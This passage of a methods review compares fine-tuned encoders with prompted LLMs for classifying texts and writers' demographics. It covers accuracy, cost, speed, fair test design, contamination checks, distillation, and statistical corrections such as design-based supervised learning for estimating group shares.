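| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 0.809 | 0.611 | 0.821 |
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.712 | 0.560 | 0.854 |
| Mean of all ten | | 0.717 | 0.553 | 0.706 |

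The average gap of one point is not significant, but the researchers rightly don't call it a tie, because the data are also compatible with an encoder lead of about 4 points. Their estimate for a new dataset is much less certain: GPT-6 Luna could be anywhere from 24 points behind the encoder to 21 points ahead.

The encoder's largest lead was on GoEmotions, which has by far the most training texts and an unusual definition of joy. Its creators' mapping merges many positive emotions into that class. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as anger and 169 as sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for the encoder. With only one large dataset, we can't tell how much of the encoder's lead came from the amount of data and how much from learning this convention. Prompting doesn't always win when the training set is small, since the two methods were about level on EMit, which has about as few training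 texts as BRIGHTER.

More capable LLMs seem to be only slightly better at classification. GPT-5 barely ranked above GPT-4o in the South Slavic study. El Assadi and colleagues tested ten LLMs on eight classification tasks and found average accuracies between 80.9% and 85.2%, although the most expensive, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost about 50 times as much to run as the cheapest. This makes sense if many of the remaining errors come from a dataset's labeling conventions, which a more capable model still can't infer. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and none of these studies includes the strongest LLMs of late 2026, so the best prompted score today may be somewhat higher.

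On the same eight tasks, El Assadi and colleagues tested a simple method that uses labelled examples but does not fine-tune an encoder. They turned the labelled training texts into frozen embeddings and gave each test text the label most common among its nearest neighbours. With the best embedding model, this method reached 90.8%, 5.6 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Encoders do badly without labels. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, tested ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that can read much longer texts. With no training on labelled data, the large version averaged 30% accuracy, barely better than the original BERT's 25%. The best listed embedding model built on ModernBERT reached 68%. So a newer encoder doesn't remove the need for labels, and prompting an LLM is the better option for a researcher who has none.

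When trained on labeled data, ModernBERT can beat prompting. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of how people seek information from chatbots, fine-tuned it to sort users' queries by type after zero-shot methods gave unsatisfactory results. None of these comparisons tests whether ModernBERT would beat prompting where an older encoder lost to it. But the choice of encoder can make a large difference. On the Kavanaugh tweets, Bucher and Martini's five models scored from 74% to 94%, with DeBERTa the best, so trying only the weakest would have set the baseline 20 points too low.

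### Cost and speed

Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on a small rented server without a graphics processor and accessed the LLMs through their makers' services, at prices from January 2026. The table gives the cost of classifying a million texts and the median time per text.

| Benchmark | Encoders, cost | Prompted LLMs, cost | Encoders, time | Prompted LLMs, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | $12–33 | $843–2,120 | 0.23–0.62 s | 0.34–1.31 s |
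| Short film phrases | $5–8 | $192–600 | 0.10–0.15 s | 0.33–1.39 s |
| News topics | $6–10 | $276–1,272 | 0.11–0.20 s | 0.33–1.43 s |
| Wikipedia entries | $7–11 | $463–2,702 | 0.13–0.21 s | 0.41–1.13 s |

An LLM's cost depends mainly on the length of the prompt. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, and an average film review with its instructions came to 333 tokens, so a million reviews cost about $833 for input and $10 for the one-token answers. Examples in the prompt raise the cost of every request. Bamman and colleagues paid $164 for GPT-4o to classify about 10,500 texts with ten examples in each prompt, which is more than $15,000 per million texts.

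Prices have since fallen enough to change the argument. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Luna costs about $20 per million short posts, although they could not verify all the prices they used. That is only about three times what the encoders cost on short film phrases.

Labelling often costs more than running either model. At an illustrative price of $1 each, 2,000 labels cost $2,000. If an encoder saves $810 per million film reviews, the savings cover that cost after about 2.5 million reviews, but if it saves only $13 per million short posts, that takes about 150 million posts. For most research projects, running costs are therefore no longer a good reason to label training data. But El Assadi and colleagues paid $154 to run Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 37 tasks in their benchmark, compared with $0.11 for an embedding model that scored about the same overall. Hidden reasoning made up 28%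 to 81% of the cost of the reasoning models they tested.

Encoders are still faster, especially on a graphics processor. *WildSEEK* reports 1,000 ModernBERT predictions in 11 seconds. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per speech for their encoder, 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most LLMs and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. They describe most LLMs as three to seven times slower, but their figures imply 30 to 70 times. Processing a million speeches one at a time would take the encoder under six hours and GPT-5 about two months. Sending many requests at once shortens the wait, as does using a decision model. OpenAI's decision service, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, scored the same as the ordinary model and answered in about a fifth of the time.

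The encoder's speed advantage depends on hardware and text length. On long film reviews, RoBERTa on the small server took a median of 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for GPT-4o.

### What should carry over to demographic labels

The cost and speed figures apply directly to demographic classification, because they depend on the length of the text, not the label. But demographic projects often need many texts per person. Classifying 100 short posts for each of a million users would cost about $2,000 with GPT-6 Luna and $500 to $800 with an encoder.

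Encoders lose accuracy on new datasets, whichever of the two kinds of label they predict. On the emotion datasets, the encoders lost 16 and 10 points when Piccolo and colleagues tested them on data from elsewhere, and the best zero-shot systems beat them by 8 to 15 points. Chen and colleagues' transferred encoders lost even more on age, so a prompted model would probably beat them too.

The effect of project-defined labels probably carries over to demographic classification, since age bands follow a dataset's own conventions while gender and party are familiar categories. The few direct comparisons fit this: prompted models did worse than encoders on age bands, about as well on gender, and better on politicians' party.

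But "everyday meaning" doesn't determine a demographic label. Annotators decide whether a post is positive by reading it, so an LLM that reads as people do will agree with them. A writer's age or gender doesn't depend on how readers interpret the post, and an encoder trained on enough labelled writers could learn where a forum's users differ from what readers expect. The LLMs' advantage on sentiment is therefore weak evidence that they have a lasting one on gender. Among the ten cultural analytics tasks, the closest parallel is distinguishing remembered stories from made-up ones. Bamman and colleagues point out that nobody could say in advance what separates the two in the text, which is also true of most differences between age groups.

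The label budgets are probably too low for demographic classification, because each text holds so little evidence. Suppose that 90% of the uses of a word such as "dreadful" are in negative reviews. A classifier needs about seven occurrences before that share is two standard errors from an even split. If women account for 55% of the uses of another word, it needs about 400. Weak cues need far more data because the number grows with 1/d², where d is the distance from an even split. On Reddit, RoBERTa had about 3,200 posts with gender labels, many times more than DeBERTa needed to outperform Jev on hate speech, but it still did not outperform GPT-4o.

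A budget for demographic labels should also count writers instead of texts, since a thousand posts by 50 people contain only 50 labels.

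## How to set up a comparison that is fair to both

Most of the demographic studies described above gave one side an advantage. Törnberg fine-tuned an English encoder on tweets in other languages, Yu and colleagues scored GPT-4o on far fewer posts than RoBERTa, and Lee and colleagues left out fine-tuned encoders altogether. The eight steps below avoid these problems. In their invented example, a researcher has posts by 5,000 forum users who gave their gender at registration, and she wants to know whether a fine-tuned encoder or a prompted LLM predicts it better.

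### Step 1: Split the data by writer

The researcher splits the data by user rather than by post, with 3,500 users for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. If a user's posts appeared in both the training and test sets, the encoder could learn her gender label in training and then recognise her test posts from a signature or her dog's name. The prompted LLM would not have this advantage. Suppose the encoder correctly classifies 65% of posts by unfamiliar writers, but a random split of posts lets it recognise the writers of a fifth of the test posts. Its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.72, and the extra seven points could easily change which model scores higher.

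Having the same authors in the training and test data can inflate scores only slightly. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.3% on unseen authors and about 90% when authors overlapped. Its classifier used a set of interpretable linguistic features, which probably gave it far fewer ways to recognise a person than an encoder that reads every word.

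*CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, points out that pieces of one long text also belong on the same side of the split. The validation users need to be separate from the training users too, because tuning would otherwise favour the settings that are best at recognising individual users.

### Step 2: Test both methods on the same writers

Both methods classify the same 1,000 test users, with one prediction per user. A refusal by the LLM counts as an error, because the encoder always has to answer. Suppose these are the results:

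| | Encoder right | Encoder wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 640 | 110 |
| LLM wrong | 80 | 170 |

The LLM's accuracy is 75% and the encoder's is 72%. McNemar's test ignores the 810 users on whom both methods were right or both were wrong, since they reveal nothing about which is better. If the methods were equally accurate, each of the other 190 users would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. With b and c as the two counts of disagreement, the test statistic is

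χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 80)² / 190 = 4.74.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the LLM's lead is statistically significant. The formula for separate samples, the only one that could be used for Yu and colleagues' results, would give a margin of error of 3.9 points on the 3-point gap.

The result of the comparison depends on how often the two methods make the same mistakes, so readers can't work it out from the two accuracies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured this overlap as the number of texts both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. On two political datasets, the average overlap between pairs of prompted LLMs was 0.52 and 0.63, while the overlap between a fine-tuned RoBERTa and the LLMs was only 0.24 and 0.27.

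In the invented table the overlap is 170 / 360 = 0.47. With the same accuracies and an overlap of 0.25, the methods would disagree on 318 users, split 174 to 144. The statistic would fall to 2.83, and the researcher would need about 1,360 test users for the same gap to be significant. Comparing an encoder with an LLM therefore requires more test users than comparing two LLMs.

McNemar's test covers accuracy but not macro F1. To compare the methods on macro F1, the researcher can draw 1,000 users at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap between the two scores. After she repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval. The same method works if she scores posts instead of users, as long as she still draws users and includes all of each user's posts.

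### Step 3: Choose an encoder that suits the texts, and tune it

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend RoBERTa as the default, with multilingual or specialised encoders for texts that need them. Text length matters as much as language when choosing an encoder. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) used a BERT model pretrained on Japanese and cut off every text after 512 tokens. This does little harm to a research abstract, but it could remove a forum user's only mention of her husband if that comes in her sixtieth post. Researchers should split long histories into pieces and add up the log-odds from each piece, or use an encoder that reads longer texts, such as ModernBERT.

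She then tries at least two encoders with several learning rates and numbers of training passes, and picks the combination that does best on the validation users. She retrains it with about five random seeds and reports the average and the spread.

A single split of a small dataset can give a misleading score. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera saw RoBERTa score 0.81 on one fold and 0.90 on another, and recommend repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times. The spread of the 100 resulting scores shows how far off a single split could be. The scores are not independent, because the 100 models share most of their training data, so dividing the spread by √100 would give far too narrow a margin of error.

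### Step 4: Work on the prompt, using validation data only

A researcher who tries twenty settings for the encoder should try a similar number of prompts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's standard script is a sensible start. It describes the task and the texts, defines each category, lists signs for and against it, gives a rule for borderline cases and fixes the output format. Revising the prompt can help a great deal. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, refined their written guidelines over several rounds on six management research tasks. Agreement between the LLM and human labels rose by 0.1 to 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

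Researchers should not choose the prompt on the test set, because the best score among many prompts is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose twenty prompts are all truly 75% accurate and a researcher scores each on 100 posts. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so if the scores varied independently, the highest would average about 83%. Prompts for the same model make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

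Choosing a prompt on labelled data also means the method is no longer zero-shot, as Piccolo and colleagues note. The researcher should state how many labels she used and give the encoder the same labels. To measure true zero-shot performance, she can write several prompts in advance and report the average and range of their scores. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) instead takes a majority vote over different wordings, which costs ten times as much.

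### Step 5: Give both methods the same information

The researcher should include in the prompt what the encoder learns from its training data, such as the share of women on the forum, the years the posts cover and the quirks of the labels. She can calculate the shares from the training users. If the prompt gives the date and the forum's name, she should add both to the start of each text the encoder reads. Both methods should get the same posts, with the same names and signatures removed.

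Telling the LLM the share of women is fair only if the researcher would know it in practice. A second run without that figure shows how well prompting works for a project with no labelled data.

### Step 6: Report a constant guess and a bag-of-words model

The constant guess gives the minimum score to beat, and the bag-of-words model shows how much of any gain above that score comes from vocabulary alone. If the encoder only matches the bag-of-words model, either the tuning failed or the posts contain little evidence beyond single words.

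The model's word weights are also a quick check on the data. If the word with the highest weight for "female" is a moderator's name, posts by or to one person are distorting the results. If it is "mum", many users may be stating their gender, and the study should score those posts separately.

### Step 7: Check for contamination

Contamination is most likely with a public corpus, because an LLM may have seen both the texts and their labels in pretraining. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) avoided most of this risk by testing on datasets from password-protected archives or from the original researchers. It quotes Li and Flanigan, who concluded that closed models are "not trustworthy baselines" in zero-shot tests.

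Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *SciLitLLM* (2024) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had seen 73% of the questions in an American history exam and did about as well on the rest. But GPT-4 could probably answer most of those questions without having seen them. Memorization can help more when the task is to guess a stranger's gender from a few posts. OpenAI found the overlap by searching the pretraining data for 50-character strings from each question, which outsiders can't do for most models.

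Researchers who can't inspect an LLM's training data can check for contamination by comparing its accuracy on texts from before and after its training cut-off. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) suggests that the same LLM may be better at classifying tweets it saw in training than newer ones. A drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the newer texts may be harder. To measure the change in difficulty, researchers can train one encoder on old posts and another on the same number of new posts, then test each on posts from its own period. If the LLM's accuracy falls from 84% to 77% while the encoders score 76% on old posts and 75% on new ones, the LLM has lost six points more than the encoders, which suggests contamination. With 1,000 test users per period, the margin of error on that six-point difference is about five points, so a smaller effect would go undetected.

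Even when the texts are new, the model may already know about their authors. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) describes work in which GPT placed US senators on a liberal-conservative scale using only their names and parties. A model that can tell which senator wrote a tweet can therefore classify the senator's politics even if the tweet is recent and contains nothing political. A simple check is to ask the model who wrote each text, as *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) did with literary passages. A researcher studying politicians could also test on those first elected after the model's training cut-off.

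### Step 8: Use a model that will still exist

A baseline is useful only if other people can run it later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, the model behind Törnberg's 93.4%. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4o snapshot that Lee and colleagues used, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Anyone who builds a better encoder after that can't test it against either model on new texts.

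A model can also change while it is still available. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names containing "latest". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that a provider may change default settings, which can alter the labels even if the researcher's code stays the same. Random variation between runs is a much smaller problem. Three runs of Gemma 4 on one of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tasks had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

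The researcher should use a dated version of any hosted model, save its answers, and add an open-weight model that she can store. The open model may be nearly as accurate. For every task on which a closed model did best, Cheng and colleagues found an open model whose performance was not detectably different statistically. However, they consider 100 to 200 documents enough for testing, and a test that small would usually miss a five-point gap. A fine-tuned encoder is easy to preserve because its saved weights always give the same answer to the same text.

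### Fine-tuning an LLM

Two options lie between prompting an LLM and fine-tuning an encoder. One is to fine-tune the LLM itself, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, so that the model uses

W + AB,

where A has r columns and B has r rows. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers and r = 8, this means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million.

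Fine-tuning usually improves an LLM, but a fine-tuned LLM does not always beat an encoder. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs and prompts on sorting Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey into 22 categories, and only a fine-tuned GPT-4o did well enough. On the conflict records in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights reached 72.9%, above the best prompted model but below ConfliBERT, an encoder with 110 million weights. In *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), where users define the classes, a fine-tuned Llama with one billion weights beat an encoder by 4% to 15%, but a single pass through the training data took about 170 times as long as training the encoder.

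The closest example in demographic classification is Aegis, a safeguard LLM that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to detect minors. It scored slightly higher than their encoder. A new fine-tuned LLM baseline should use an open-weight model, because OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and on 6 January 2027 will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. OpenAI also retires fine-tuned models along with their base models.

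### Training an encoder on LLM-made labels

The other option is to have an LLM label the training texts and fine-tune a small model on those labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotions in Polish texts, used DeepSeek-V3 to label each text three times, took the majority answer, had people check the labels, and fine-tuned four smaller models. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) asks the LLM for several candidate labels instead of one and trains a small model to choose among them. This method beat several others that relied on an LLM or a small model.

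Small models trained this way can come close to the LLM's F1. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a ModernBERT trained on both the true labels and a fine-tuned Llama's probabilities kept at least 97% of the Llama's F1. It classified about 90 texts a second, compared with the Llama's two. The result comes from a single random seed.

An encoder trained only on an LLM's labels learns the LLM's systematic mistakes, just as one trained on annotators' labels learns theirs, so the test labels must come from another source. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used Llama Guard, a safety model, to label its training texts but not its test set, because the scores would otherwise measure only agreement with Llama Guard. The precaution mattered because Llama Guard's macro F1 on the true labels was 0.517.

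### Estimating a group's share of a population

Researchers most often use demographic classifiers to estimate what share of a population belongs to a group, and an accurate classifier can still get that share badly wrong. *Prompt Selection Matters* gives the example of an LLM that errs only by labeling Republican tweets as Democratic. With 500 tweets from each party and 90% accuracy, it would label 600 tweets Democratic and 400 Republican. Von der Heyde and colleagues found such distortions in practice, as their category shares differed when they did not fine-tune the LLM.

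Suppose that a classifier finds 80% of the women on a forum and wrongly labels 30% of the men as women. Let π be the true share of women, R the recall for women and F the share of men labelled as women. The share that the classifier reports is

q = Rπ + F(1 − π).

The first term counts the women it finds and the second the men it mislabels. Solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F).

If a classifier labels 80% of women and 30% of men as women, and it reports 45% women overall, the true share is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30. With more than two groups, there is one equation per group, and the researcher solves them together. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) traces such corrections to a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine.

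The correction fails if the error rates differ in the new population. If the classifier finds only 70% of the women on a forum and mislabels 40% of the men, it will label 45% of people there as women when the true share is 17%. Correcting with the old rates would give 30%. Error rates can change a lot between sites, as they did when Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on text from another source.

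A weak classifier also makes the estimate unstable, because the formula divides by R − F. With R = 0.55 and F = 0.45, an error of one point in q becomes an error of ten points in π. The formula can even give an impossible estimate. In the first example, a reported share of 25% would give −10%, which is a sign that the rates don't hold.

Uncertainty in the rates matters too. If the researcher measured them on 120 women and 280 men, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the classifier has labelled a million users.

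### Design-based supervised learning

When the researcher can find out the true category of some users in the population itself, she can avoid relying on error rates from elsewhere. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning (DSL). The researcher draws users at random with a known probability p and obtains their true labels. She then trains a simple model on those users to predict the true label from the classifier's label. With g as this prediction, y as the true label (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), and s as 1 for checked users and 0 for the rest, each user gets the value

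ỹ = g + (s / p)(y − g).

Only checked users have their predictions corrected, and the correction is large because each one stands in for 1/p users. Since s is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, s/p averages 1 over repeated draws, so g cancels out and ỹ equals y on average. This holds however bad the classifier is, as long as p is known and above zero for every user.

Suppose the researcher checks 400 users and finds 120 women, 96 of whom the classifier labelled correctly, and 280 men, 84 of whom it labelled as women. DSL estimates the share of women at 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.0 points. Using only the 400 checked users would give a margin of 4.5 points, so this classifier adds little. The formula based on R and F would give a margin of 9 points with the same 400 users, so it makes sense only when nobody can check users in the target population.

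Egami and colleagues tested DSL on existing datasets, with labels from the LLM flan-ul2 and 100 correct labels per dataset. On misinformation, the LLM was right 77.6% of the time, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With DSL, the average error was close to zero and the interval contained the true share in 96.2% of trials.

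DSL has two limits that matter for demographic work. It treats the classified category as the outcome, but a study of whether women oppose a vaccine more than men uses gender to explain opposition. It also needs correct labels for a random sample. If the researcher asks 400 users for their age and only 150 reply, she no longer knows the probability of obtaining each user's label. Annotators can label every sampled user by guessing from the profile, but they make mistakes. To address this, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have experts recheck a random part of the human labels. They correct the human labels first and then the classifier's. This reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the rechecked labels.

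### Wrong conclusions from LLM labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 tasks from earlier social science studies, one based on Törnberg's tweets, using several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. They ran each test with the true labels and again with the LLM's, and counted the conclusion from the LLM's labels as wrong if it differed in statistical significance or direction.

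The models' labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which is barely better than the 53% expected from random labels. This error rate is the average of two rates, one for cases where the true labels showed a difference and one for cases where they showed none. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the true labels showed none. Where the true labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%, so its error rate is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. On some tasks, even models with an F1 above 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion more than half the time. The party task was among the riskiest, with an error rate above 65% for some models.

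These figures probably overstate the danger for a typical study. A true result counts as wrong if its p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Baumann and colleagues tested only LLMs, so the study doesn't show that a fine-tuned encoder would be safer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared both kinds of model and found that the choice of model could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

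A researcher who deliberately picked a favourable model and prompt could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, and for 70% even when choosing only among the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. The same advice applies to the choice of encoder, seed and cut-off.

With 100 human labels and no LLM, false positives fell to about 10%. Corrections such as DSL also brought them down to the intended level, but the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher comparing the views of men and women will therefore probably need to check many more than 100 users if the difference is small.
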